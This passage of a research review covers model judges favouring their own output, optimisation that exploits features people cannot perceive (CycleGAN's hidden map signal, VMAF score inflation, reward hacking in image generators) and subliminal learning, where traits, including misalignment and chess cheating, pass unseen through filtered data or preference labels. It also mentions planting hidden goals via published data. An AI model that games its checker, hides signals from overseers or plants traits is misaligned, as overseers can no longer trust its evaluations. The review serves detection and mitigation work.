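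Labels do not always have this effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed the medical judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The labels were the models' real names, so the models' reputations could also have influenced the judges.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge's own text is compared with | Control for quality | Self-preference when authorship is hidden |
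|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | A human text about the same item | Each writer's appeal to all choosers | 1.9 points, could be chance |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's bad answer | Both are worse than the same third answer | About a tenth of the original estimate |
| Pombal and colleagues | Unrelated models' failures | A program checks each criterion | Clear in 8 of 12 judges on code, 2 of 12 on instructions |
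| *Self- and Other-Labels* | Other models' selections | Adjustment for selector and judge | None, without two undiscriminating judges |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' rankings of the same answer | The answer stays the same | 1.22 places out of eight |

In the studies with the largest effects, the text being judged reflects the model's opinion about the right medical treatment or its understanding of a programming problem, and the studies' controls for quality don't remove this influence. A model that misreads a programming task when writing the code may well misread it again when marking it, and would then pass its own mistake even without recognising the code as its own. A product description that lists given features leaves much less room for opinions, which may be why the effect didn't appear there.

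Żatuchin makes this point about an earlier study, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which models answered questions using one passage found by search and another written by a model. The models relied more on passages they had written themselves, but such a passage repeats the answer the model would have given anyway, so the models may have favored that answer rather than their own writing. They relied nearly as much on passages written by another model from the same family.

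But shared beliefs can't be the whole explanation. When Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' answers that made the same mistake, their results hardly changed, although the estimates became less precise.

Whether models favour their own text also depends on the task. In *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators but Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Chen, Jin and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using passages fetched from a collection of documents. According to Żatuchin's summary of their results, models favoured their own text when the prompt asked about style, but not when they needed the facts in a passage to answer a question. A judge may therefore be less affected by how a text reads when it has to use the text than when it only has to say which text it prefers.

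### Who is right about quality?

People faced the same choices as the models only in the first of these experiments, which covered products, papers and films. The later experiments compare judges with programs or with one another, so they can show that a judge favours itself, but not that people would have judged differently.

In studies that include human evaluators, people often disagree with the model judges, and the judges disagree with one another. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared human and model ratings of AI-written answers in global health. GPT-5 was stricter than the human evaluators, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient. If a model were as strict as the people, its odds ratio for giving a higher rating would be 1. The ratio was a third for GPT-5 and almost six for Gemini. Claude came closest to the people, at 0.88, but the estimate was too uncertain to pass the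 study's test of equivalence. GPT-5 and Gemini can't both be right about how good the answers were, but their disagreement doesn't show that the people were right.

With code, running the tests shows whether the judge's preference was right, and sometimes it is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that when strong judges prefer their own answers to questions with checkable solutions, those answers are mostly correct. People who disagreed with the judges in such cases would usually be wrong.

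Most comparisons between product descriptions have no known right answer. A judge that chooses GPT-4's version 89% of the time is a poor guide to what people like, but people's preferences don't settle which product is better, because good prose can mislead people too. Researchers could test whether judges and people are misled by pairing products of known, unequal quality and having a model describe the worse one. Each pair would then have a right answer against which to check both groups' choices.

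## What happens when a system is optimised against a checker that sees more than people do?

Developers often train a model to raise an evaluator's score, or generate many outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods favour any feature that raises the score, whether or not people can perceive it. They can therefore select for imperceptible features that nobody was looking for or knew existed.

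### Why optimisation takes the cheaper route

Suppose an output scores 5 and the pass mark is 7. Each unit of effort adds 0.2 points if it goes into quality that people can see, and 0.5 points if it goes into a pattern that they cannot see. Passing takes ten units of effort through visible quality but only four through the pattern, so a process that minimises effort will leave the visible quality unchanged.

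Most training methods don't choose a single route. They change everything at once, in proportion to its effect on the score. If q is the number of units of visible quality and h the number of units of the pattern, the score is

s = 5 + 0.2q + 0.5h

A training step of size t adds 0.2t to quality (q) and 0.5t to the pattern (h). This raises the score by 0.2 × 0.2t = 0.04t through quality and 0.5 × 0.5t = 0.25t through the pattern. When the score reaches 7, quality has contributed about 0.28 points and the pattern about 1.72, or 86% of the gain.

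Keeping only the highest-scoring of many outputs has a similar effect without any training. If quality and the pattern vary independently across outputs, with normal distributions of equal spread, the pattern accounts on average for the same 86% of that output's lead in score over a typical one.

People would notice a slight improvement at most, and they might find the output worse. Suppose the pattern also visibly reduces sharpness, and people would mark the output down by 0.1 points per unit of pattern. The 3.4 units would then lower their rating by about 0.34 points, more than the 0.28 gained, and the evaluator would still pass the output. Real evaluators can be exploited in many such ways, since models trained on labels tend to rely on non-robust features.

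Using people as the evaluators changes how a system can exploit the evaluation but doesn't prevent all exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. Training produced a hand that moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Because the problem was plain to anyone who knew where to look, the researchers were able to fix it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

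### The detail that came back from the map

CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another, is a clear case of a system satisfying its checker in a way that nobody intended or could see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The method trains two translators together, F to turn photographs into maps and G to turn maps into photographs.

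The training has two aims. The translators' maps should look like real maps and their photographs like real photographs, which two further networks check. Each translation should also be reversible, so that a photograph turned into a map and back again matches the original. The *cycle-consistency loss* measures how far the system falls short of this:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the double bars measure how much two pictures differ. Training reduces this loss. The map was meant to preserve the information in visible form, as roads, buildings and parks.

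Many photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places, correspond to the same map, so G should not have been able to reconstruct a photograph exactly from its map. But when Chu and colleagues gave the trained system a new photograph, converting it to a map and back returned a nearly identical picture. A white roof in the photograph had a pattern of black dots, which reappeared in the right places even though the map showed that area as solid grey. The same happened with nearly every photograph, and with other collections of pictures.

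The researchers then searched the generated map for the missing detail. When they amplified the contrast within small areas, they found fine texture in regions that had looked solid.

They also added random noise to the maps before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the resulting photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as an ordinary compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map had little effect. The translator therefore got most of the detail from faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and hardly any from the broad shapes that people recognise as a map.

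Chu and colleagues also tested how orderly this code was. They edited a tree into a grass field in the photograph, made a second version with the tree elsewhere, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. The changes did not work reliably on other maps and sometimes produced no tree.

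The training rewarded an accurate round trip, and using faint pixel values was the easiest way to achieve one. The networks that checked whether the maps looked real did not prevent this. Dharna and colleagues include the case as evidence that unintended solutions also occur outside reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

Unlike in the invented example, the CycleGAN translator that read the signal was also learning. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, because the other network got better at writing the signal and G became more sensitive to it. Chu and colleagues therefore advise caution with any training objective that passes one network's output through another, including the common practice of using a network's internal values to measure how similar two pictures look. The same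 caution applies to developers who update a reward model while training another model against it.

### Random changes mostly failed to remove it

A little noise destroyed the signal, which suggests adding noise or blur during training as a remedy. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, tried this with systems that edit photographs of faces, which often use cycle consistency too. One such system, StarGAN, added glasses to a face but lost the wrinkles and moles. When the researchers ran the edited picture through StarGAN again to remove the glasses, almost all the wrinkles and moles returned.

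They isolated the signal by instructing the system to change nothing. The output should have matched the original photograph, but the hair and wrinkles were clearly different, and a second pass restored the original almost perfectly. The signal also made the system worse at editing. When they gave it an edited picture and a new instruction, it tended to return the original face instead of following the instruction.

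Gao and colleagues then blurred, flipped and rotated the edited pictures during training, but the system still met the cycle requirement without producing realistic detail. A likely reason is that Chu and colleagues had applied noise to a system that had never encountered it, whereas optimisation with noise present can settle on a signal that survives it. The same applies to normalisation. Cleaning an output before scoring it removes a pattern that developed without the cleaning, but if training includes the cleaning step, only patterns that survive it raise the score.

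Another option was to penalise any difference between the original and the output when the instruction was to change nothing. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty left faces unchanged even when the instruction was to edit them.

Making the signal unnecessary helped more. Their own system passes the fine detail of the original photograph directly to the last stages of the network, so the network no longer has to hide it in the edited picture. An extra network also checks whether the fine detail looks real. Similarly, Chu and colleagues had proposed that a system producing maps could store the detail openly in a fourth channel alongside the three colour channels. People looking at the map would still not see the detail, but an overseer would know where to find it.

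### A video score that viewers did not share

People can often see the changes that raise a video's quality score but don't think they improve the picture. Streaming companies compress video with codecs, which have an encoder that shrinks the file and a decoder that rebuilds the picture. Netflix developed VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) to compare codecs without asking viewers every time. It compares a processed video with the original, takes several measurements, and uses a model fitted to viewers' ratings to combine them into a score, normally from 0 to 100.

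In July 2020 Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explained for Netflix why the score could be too generous. One of the measurements estimates a local gain,

g = σ₁₂ / σ₁²

where σ₁₂ is the covariance between the original and the processed picture in a small area, and σ₁² is the variance of the original. Compression usually blurs a picture, which gives a gain below 1. Stretching the contrast by half gives a gain of 1.5, and VMAF can then rate the result above a perfect copy. Viewers may like a little extra contrast or sharpness, but VMAF kept rewarding it after the adjustment had gone too far.

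Netflix therefore released a version called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which caps gain at 1 and limits another measurement in a similar way. Li tested both versions on one frame of a standard video. VMAF normally caps scores at 100, but the table shows the uncapped scores.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast increased | 144.0 | 78.7 |
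| Compressed with ordinary settings | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with an encoder tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows matter most for comparing codecs. The tuned encoder scores almost ten points higher on VMAF but almost six points lower on NEG.

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues applied ordinary adjustments of tone, contrast and sharpness to 618 videos. The most effective adjustment raised VMAF scores by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. In a test with six of the videos, 114 people gave 1,584 answers about which of two versions looked better. They chose the original over an adjusted version in 58.3% of cases, even though the adjustments had raised VMAF by an average of 46%.

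Siniukov and colleagues conclude that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but 58.3% suggests a mild preference for the original. The test compared six versions of each video, so about a third of the answers, or some 530, should have involved the original, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. However, people ranked one adjustment above the original. A change that raises the VMAF score can therefore also look better to viewers, though the size of the improvement differs.

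NEG was harder to inflate, but the best adjustment still raised it by 5.93% on average and by 23.6% at most, with a rise of more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. The same kind of adjustment, tuned for VMAF, had come last in the viewer test. *VMAF explained*, a guide from the software developer Fora Soft, nevertheless describes NEG as allowing comparisons that people cannot game by sharpening the video.

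The evidence is mixed on whether NEG is a worse guide than VMAF to ordinary compressed video. Li found that NEG agreed with viewers no less than VMAF did on two collections. *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021), which drew on several hundred viewers, found that NEG followed their ratings less closely. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don’t Mislead* reports a more recent test on neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress pictures. Both versions had a correlation of about 0.9 with viewers' ratings in that test.

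### Damage without a designed attack

The viewers in these tests judged adjustments that researchers had chosen in order to raise the score. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, showed that ordinary training can also raise it. To make the pictures look better, they further trained either the encoder or the decoder of three neural image codecs, with NEG as the only measure of picture quality.

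They also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared error between the pixel values of two pictures. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The table shows the results of training the decoders.

| Codec | NEG before | NEG after | PSNR before | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | 79.8 | 85.1 | 31.6 dB | 13.9 dB |
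| Mbt2018 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 31.7 dB | 20.9 dB |
| TCM | 87.2 | 89.9 | 35.2 dB | 13.6 dB |

For the first codec, a gain of about five points in NEG came with almost 60 times as much squared error. The damage was also visible, which matters because PSNR, a measure based on squared error, is a poor guide to what people like. Horizontal lines covered the first codec's pictures, and the other two codecs produced fine checkerboard patterns that showed on closer inspection. Retraining only the last block of the first decoder, which holds well under 1% of the decoder's parameters, lowered its PSNR to 23.5 decibels. Training the encoders did less harm, lowering PSNR by about two to three decibels.

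Fingscheidt and colleagues addressed this by keeping some weight on simpler measures, mixing NEG with the squared error and a version of SSIM. Even with 80% of the weight on NEG and 10% on each of the others, the first decoder kept nearly all of its accuracy, with a PSNR of 31.1. Its NEG score still rose to 81.8, a gain of about two points, compared with five without the other measures. The researchers judged the pictures by inspecting examples, so it is not yet known whether viewers would prefer the mixed version to the original codec.

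The simpler measures help because they leave fewer ways to raise the score without improving the picture. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* that changing any pixel of a perfect copy lowers its PSNR, while a learned metric responds to changes in much more complicated ways. Learned metrics usually agree better with viewers, so developers face a trade-off between a metric's agreement with human judgement and its resistance to optimisation. Antsiferova and colleagues also note that the codecs with the best VMAF scores in a 2021 comparison were not the ones viewers rated best.

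VMAF remains a standard tool, and developers still optimise for it. The widely used encoder SVT-AV1 has added a mode tuned to raise the VMAF score, according to StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation*. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev, 2025) found that changing the brightness of part of a picture by about 10 levels could raise VMAF by about 60%.

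In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of the metric, which Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *VMAF v1*. The NEG limits are now on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*. The old version mainly penalised lost detail, so the new one also measures impairments that were not in the original video, such as blocky patterns. It might therefore penalise the lines and checkerboards more heavily, but Fingscheidt and colleagues published their tests four months before the release and did not test the new version as a training target.

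### Image generators and their rewards

Reward models for image generation have the same weakness, with less to restrain it because there is no original picture to compare the output with. Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained an open image generator, Janus-Pro, with several rewards. "Reward hacking" means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

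| Reward | What it scores | Tendency in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, over-saturated colours, and objects in the wrong places |
| GDino | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asked for | Simple scenes built around the objects, with less realism |
| ORM | Whether a multimodal model thinks the picture matches the prompt | Much the same as GDino |
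| HPS and GDino together | Both | Steadier progress, but still over-saturated |

Each reward improved the quality it measured and usually worsened others. All four set-ups also produced distorted shapes, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged into a bear's head.

Combining HPS and GDino helped with faults that only one of them penalises, but it couldn't help with distorted shapes, because neither reliably penalises them. Hong and colleagues tested this on 202 pairs of pictures, with one clean and one distorted picture for the same prompt in each pair. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the distorted one higher in 94, which is close to chance. GDino gave both the same score in 143 pairs. With ties counted as half correct, the accuracy of eight existing rewards ranged from 0.39 to 0.68.

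*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why adding rewards together is not enough. The highest score that a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. Suppose the best picture of a grey wall scores 0.6 and the best picture of a sunset scores 0.9. If training aims for 0.9 on both, it keeps pushing the wall's score up even after the picture is as good as it can be, when only tricks can raise the score further. Ba and colleagues prove that a shared target can lead to reward hacking on some prompts, whatever the weights on the rewards.

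The quality of the rewards matters too. CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits its prompt, predicted people's preferences in only 60.3% of cases. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while two rewards that predict human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Overseers can use such disagreements as a warning. Ba and colleagues' method sets a separate target for each prompt and drops a weak reward when a vision-language model detects early signs of damage in the pictures. People preferred its pictures nearly 80% of the time, but only 17.1% of the pictures improved on all four rewards, so the conflict between rewards remained.

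### What ArtifactReward changed

Hong and colleagues instead added a reward for the fault that the others had missed. They collected about 200 generated pictures, some clean and some distorted, and used them to refine the wording of a question to an existing vision-language model. The question asks whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p₁ and "no" a probability of p₂, the new reward, ArtifactReward, is

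p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

It picked the clean picture with an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs. The researchers built it for this task, so it had an advantage over the other rewards in this comparison.

ArtifactReward's effect on training was clearest in the larger of two generators. Before the extra training, its pictures scored 0.547 for realism and 0.553 for aesthetic quality. Training with HPS alone lowered realism to 0.475 and raised aesthetic quality to 0.653. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661 but reduced aesthetic quality to 0.582. In the smaller generator, HPS alone improved realism, and adding ArtifactReward improved it further but again reduced aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues attribute this reduction to less exaggerated colour.

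GPT-4o gave these scores and two other models gave those on a second benchmark, so most of the evidence that the pictures improved comes from automated evaluators. But the distorted limbs are easy to see, and the example pictures support the scores. A more lasting concern is that ArtifactReward becomes a target once it is used in training. It ranked the distorted picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer or stronger optimisation could favour the distortions it misses.

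### When nobody can label the fault

ArtifactReward depends on people being able to recognise a distorted picture, and the vision-language model in Ba and colleagues' method also relies on visible signs of damage. Neither approach would have worked on the CycleGAN maps. People asked which maps contained a hidden signal would have been close to guessing, and a reward built from their guesses would have penalised maps more or less at random.

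A developer can label outputs as coming from before or after optimisation without anyone having to see the fault. A classifier trained on those labels might learn to tell the outputs apart by differences that no person can perceive. But optimisation also brings real improvements, and a reward that penalised everything the classifier had learned would discourage those too. People's quality ratings can help to separate the real improvements from the faults. In the invented example, the evaluator's score rises by 2 points while the visible improvement is worth 0.28. Raters who compared the outputs could show that most of the gain is worth nothing to them, even if they couldn't say what produced it.

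Chu and colleagues noticed instead that the system did better than it should have. A plain grey roof on a map can't show where the black dots were, so the information had to be somewhere else. This reasoning works only when we know the best an honest solution can do. We know that for a map, but nobody knows the highest score that an honest essay or picture could get from a reward model.

Developers can also give a system less reason to use a signal people can't perceive, without identifying that signal. Gao and colleagues gave their system a legitimate way to carry the detail, which requires knowing why the system needs the hidden signal. Fingscheidt and colleagues included measures that penalise any departure from the original, which requires having an original. A codec has one, but a system that writes an essay or draws a picture from a prompt does not.

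## Can scores and training data carry traits that no reader can see?

Training can favour hidden features that raise a score, but it can also change a model in ways unrelated to its task. A language model can acquire a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from data in which no reader can find any sign of owls. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the effect, and later experiments produced something similar using only a judge's choices or scores.

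### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. They usually filter the outputs first to remove anything the student should not learn.

Cloud and colleagues tested whether filtering is enough. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, to tell a teacher model that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that broke a strict format, which left only numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers and asked it many questions about its favourite animal.

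Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports the GPT-4.1 results from the version published in Nature. Student models trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The second group is a control, because training on numbers might have changed the answers by itself. Training on code written by the teacher had the same effect.

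Misalignment transferred too. The researchers took a teacher that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. So did students trained on the teacher's reasoning about mathematical problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband.

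The filters might have missed something, so the researchers looked for the traits in the data. They read many examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models prompted to classify the data could not detect the traits reliably, and neither could a model given the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. This differs from the earlier cases of perceptual asymmetry because a model that only reads the data does no better than a person, and the trait appears only after a model is trained on the data. It also differs from a watermark because nobody put the pattern there on purpose or holds a key to it.

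### Why shared starting weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

The reason is easiest to see when the teacher has moved only slightly from the starting point. The change that made it love owls also slightly alters its outputs on every other subject, including numbers. Training the student to match those numbers adjusts each weight according to its effect on the mismatch. Because both models started from the same weights, these are largely the weights whose change produced the mismatch in the first place. If training minimises the squared error, the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's earlier change is proportional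 to

‖JΔ‖²

where Δ is the teacher's change in weights and J records how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. For a student with different starting weights, J is different and the guarantee fails. The theorem covers only one small step, and it doesn't say that any particular trait will become strong enough to notice.

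Experiments with different models fit this account. A GPT-4.1 nano model picked up a teacher's preferences from numbers the teacher generated when the teacher was also GPT-4.1 nano, but Qwen2.5 did not. Preferences also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small image classifier to imitate another one, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits even though they never showed it any digits or any of the other classifier's outputs that name a digit.

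### A judge that only chooses

The teacher in these experiments wrote the training data, whereas an evaluator usually just scores or ranks what the student has written. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator can pass on a trait just by choosing between responses.

The student was a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and it wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was another copy, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers did not ask for its opinion. They calculated how likely it would have been to write each continuation c itself, with the biased prompt and with a neutral one, and took the difference:

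Δs(c) = log p(c | biased prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

Suppose continuation A has a log-probability of −40 with the biased prompt and −41 with the neutral one, while B has −37 and −36.5. Subtracting the neutral value from the biased one gives A a score of +1 and B a score of −0.5, so A ranks higher even though B is more likely with either prompt. The subtraction cancels most of what makes a list of numbers likely in general and leaves the effect of the cat-loving prompt.

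For each prompt, the highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The student trained on these labels in the *normal* condition and on the reversed labels in the *swapped* condition. In the *control* condition, both of the judge's prompts were neutral, so every difference was zero and the researchers ranked the continuations by ordinary log-probability instead.

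The table shows the results of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The researchers measured the student's preference by the probabilities it gave to five animals in multiple-choice questions.

| Judge's animal | Normal, compared with control | Swapped, compared with control | Gap | Questions on which the normal student favoured the animal more than the swapped one |
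|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 52% |

The gap between the normal and swapped students is the best evidence that the labels carried the preference, because both groups trained on the same pairs of texts. The gap is large for cats and lions but close to zero for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect this is because the judge had a weaker preference for pandas to begin with.

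Imitating the preferred answers had less effect, with gaps of 1.2 to 2.3 points. A second round of judging and training widened the imitation gaps for all three animals but narrowed the DPO gaps, to 8.2 points for cats and 0.2 for pandas. The paper's claim that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for imitation.

The paper describes each label as one bit of information. Picking the best and worst of five answers can convey up to log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3, but that is still far less than a teacher's written answer contains.

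This setup differs from ordinary model judging in that the student and judge were copies of the same fairly small model, and the score required access to the judge's probabilities. In a further test, the judge compared two answers and named the one it preferred. When the judge's bias came only from the system prompt, the normal student favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With no transfer, the figures should be around 50%, so if anything the labels moved the student away from the judge's animal. When the judge had already been trained to love the animal, the figure rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but was only 2% for cats.

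### One judge and one score

Like real training pipelines, the experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) didn't subtract a neutral judge's score from a biased one's. Students wrote lists of numbers or invented words in groups of eight attempts, and one judge scored each attempt by its log-probability. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To separate the trait from training's other effects, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a preference for a different animal.

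The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and dropped two that failed an initial check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved significantly towards its own judge's animal. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges. The students still changed as much overall, but their preferences no longer moved towards their own judge's animal.

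The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale, for example, means the relative probability of the two animals' names differs by about 7% between the paired runs. The animal students actually named seemed to change in only two of the 12 combinations the researchers checked. A judge that liked harsh answers moved one student's description of itself towards harshness, but the choices this implied changed by less than one percentage point. In some similar tests, the student ended up further from the judge's preference.

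These experiments show that a label or score can carry more than a judgment of quality, but they don't show that deployed judges pass on traits. Kim and Choi's judge scored each text by the probability that it would have written the text itself, rather than against a rubric, and their student models had fewer than two billion weights. A score out of ten reveals much less about a judge's probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues' poor results when their judge had to name its choice suggest that such a score also transmits less of the trait.

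### When traits transfer

Subliminal learning is sensitive to the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, which is why they called it an artefact. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* attributes this failure to the training settings. With a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples, traits also transferred when all the weights were trained.

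Some traits don't transfer even with favourable settings. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that a system prompt such as "You love cats" causes in a model's activations, then added that shift directly to an unmodified model. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), this produced no preference, and students didn't acquire one from teachers prompted to love those animals. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns the teacher's shift from the numbers the teacher generates. Another model represents the same animal with different activations, so it learns little from those numbers.

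In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that traits more complex than a favourite animal can transfer. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated in a chess game that it could not otherwise win, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers alone.

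Shared starting weights help a trait pass from teacher to student, but it can pass without them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and counted those that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of these gains were large, up to 61.1 points.

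### Different models and cleaner data

This evidence supports building the student on a different base model from its teacher and its judge. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge and student had different base models. But this protection is incomplete. Besides the exceptions Tang and colleagues reported, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that some subsets of ordinary preference data can pass hidden traits to models from several families.

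Rewriting the data is less dependable. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model biased toward an animal paraphrased texts faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, also got inconsistent results from paraphrasing. Penalising the student for departing from the original model early in training, then relaxing the penalty, worked better. When students learned from a biased teacher's mathematical reasoning, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of the teacher's favoured animal from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. The students' accuracy in mathematics still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty,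 although one of the five models lost about seven points of its gain.

A program can sometimes find traits in training data that readers miss. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable, reasoning that the teacher's own prompt should fit the data best. Their method identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples and earlier scores never identified it. The search was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its activations instead of its prompt.

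### Records of where data came from

A developer has to know which models are related to keep them apart. Names are a poor guide, as the transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows, and reading the data doesn't help either. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest in their Nature paper, quoted by Live Science, that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

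A useful record would state which model wrote each dataset, which checkpoint that model came from and what system prompt it had. The experiments with judges suggest that it should also include these facts about any model that scored or selected the data. If a developer later discovers that a model was misaligned, they could use these records to find every dataset it wrote or labelled and every model trained on them.

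Records are hardest to get for training data from outside sources. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden goal and publish useful training data written by it. Anyone who trained the same base model on that data might then pass the goal on to their own model. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, whose own records could help them trace an accident.

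Someone who knows the source can also look for a trait nobody has thought to test for. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) take several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks and train a copy of the same model on each. The copies learn different skills, but the trait should change their weights in much the same way. The researchers looked for the most consistent change and used it to identify teachers' favourite animals without knowing them in advance, and to suppress the preference with almost no loss of performance. The method always finds some consistent change, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to exaggerate that change in a model and see how its behaviour differs.

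## How can overseers tell that a verdict rests on something people cannot see?

Rereading an output can't reveal a feature that people don't perceive, so an overseer has to change the output or the evaluator and see what happens to the score. No single test finds every kind of hidden feature, and the most thorough tests take too many resources to run on everything.

### Changing the output and scoring it again

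The easiest test is to make a change that people don't care about and score the output again. An overseer can save a picture as a high-quality JPEG, re-render a document, or paraphrase an answer. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024), a comparison of defences for image-quality metrics, covers resizing, cropping, mirroring and blurring, which also work as test changes if slight enough.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives each of ten pictures a score out of ten. It then scores the same files again, and finally scores JPEG copies that people cannot tell apart from the originals.

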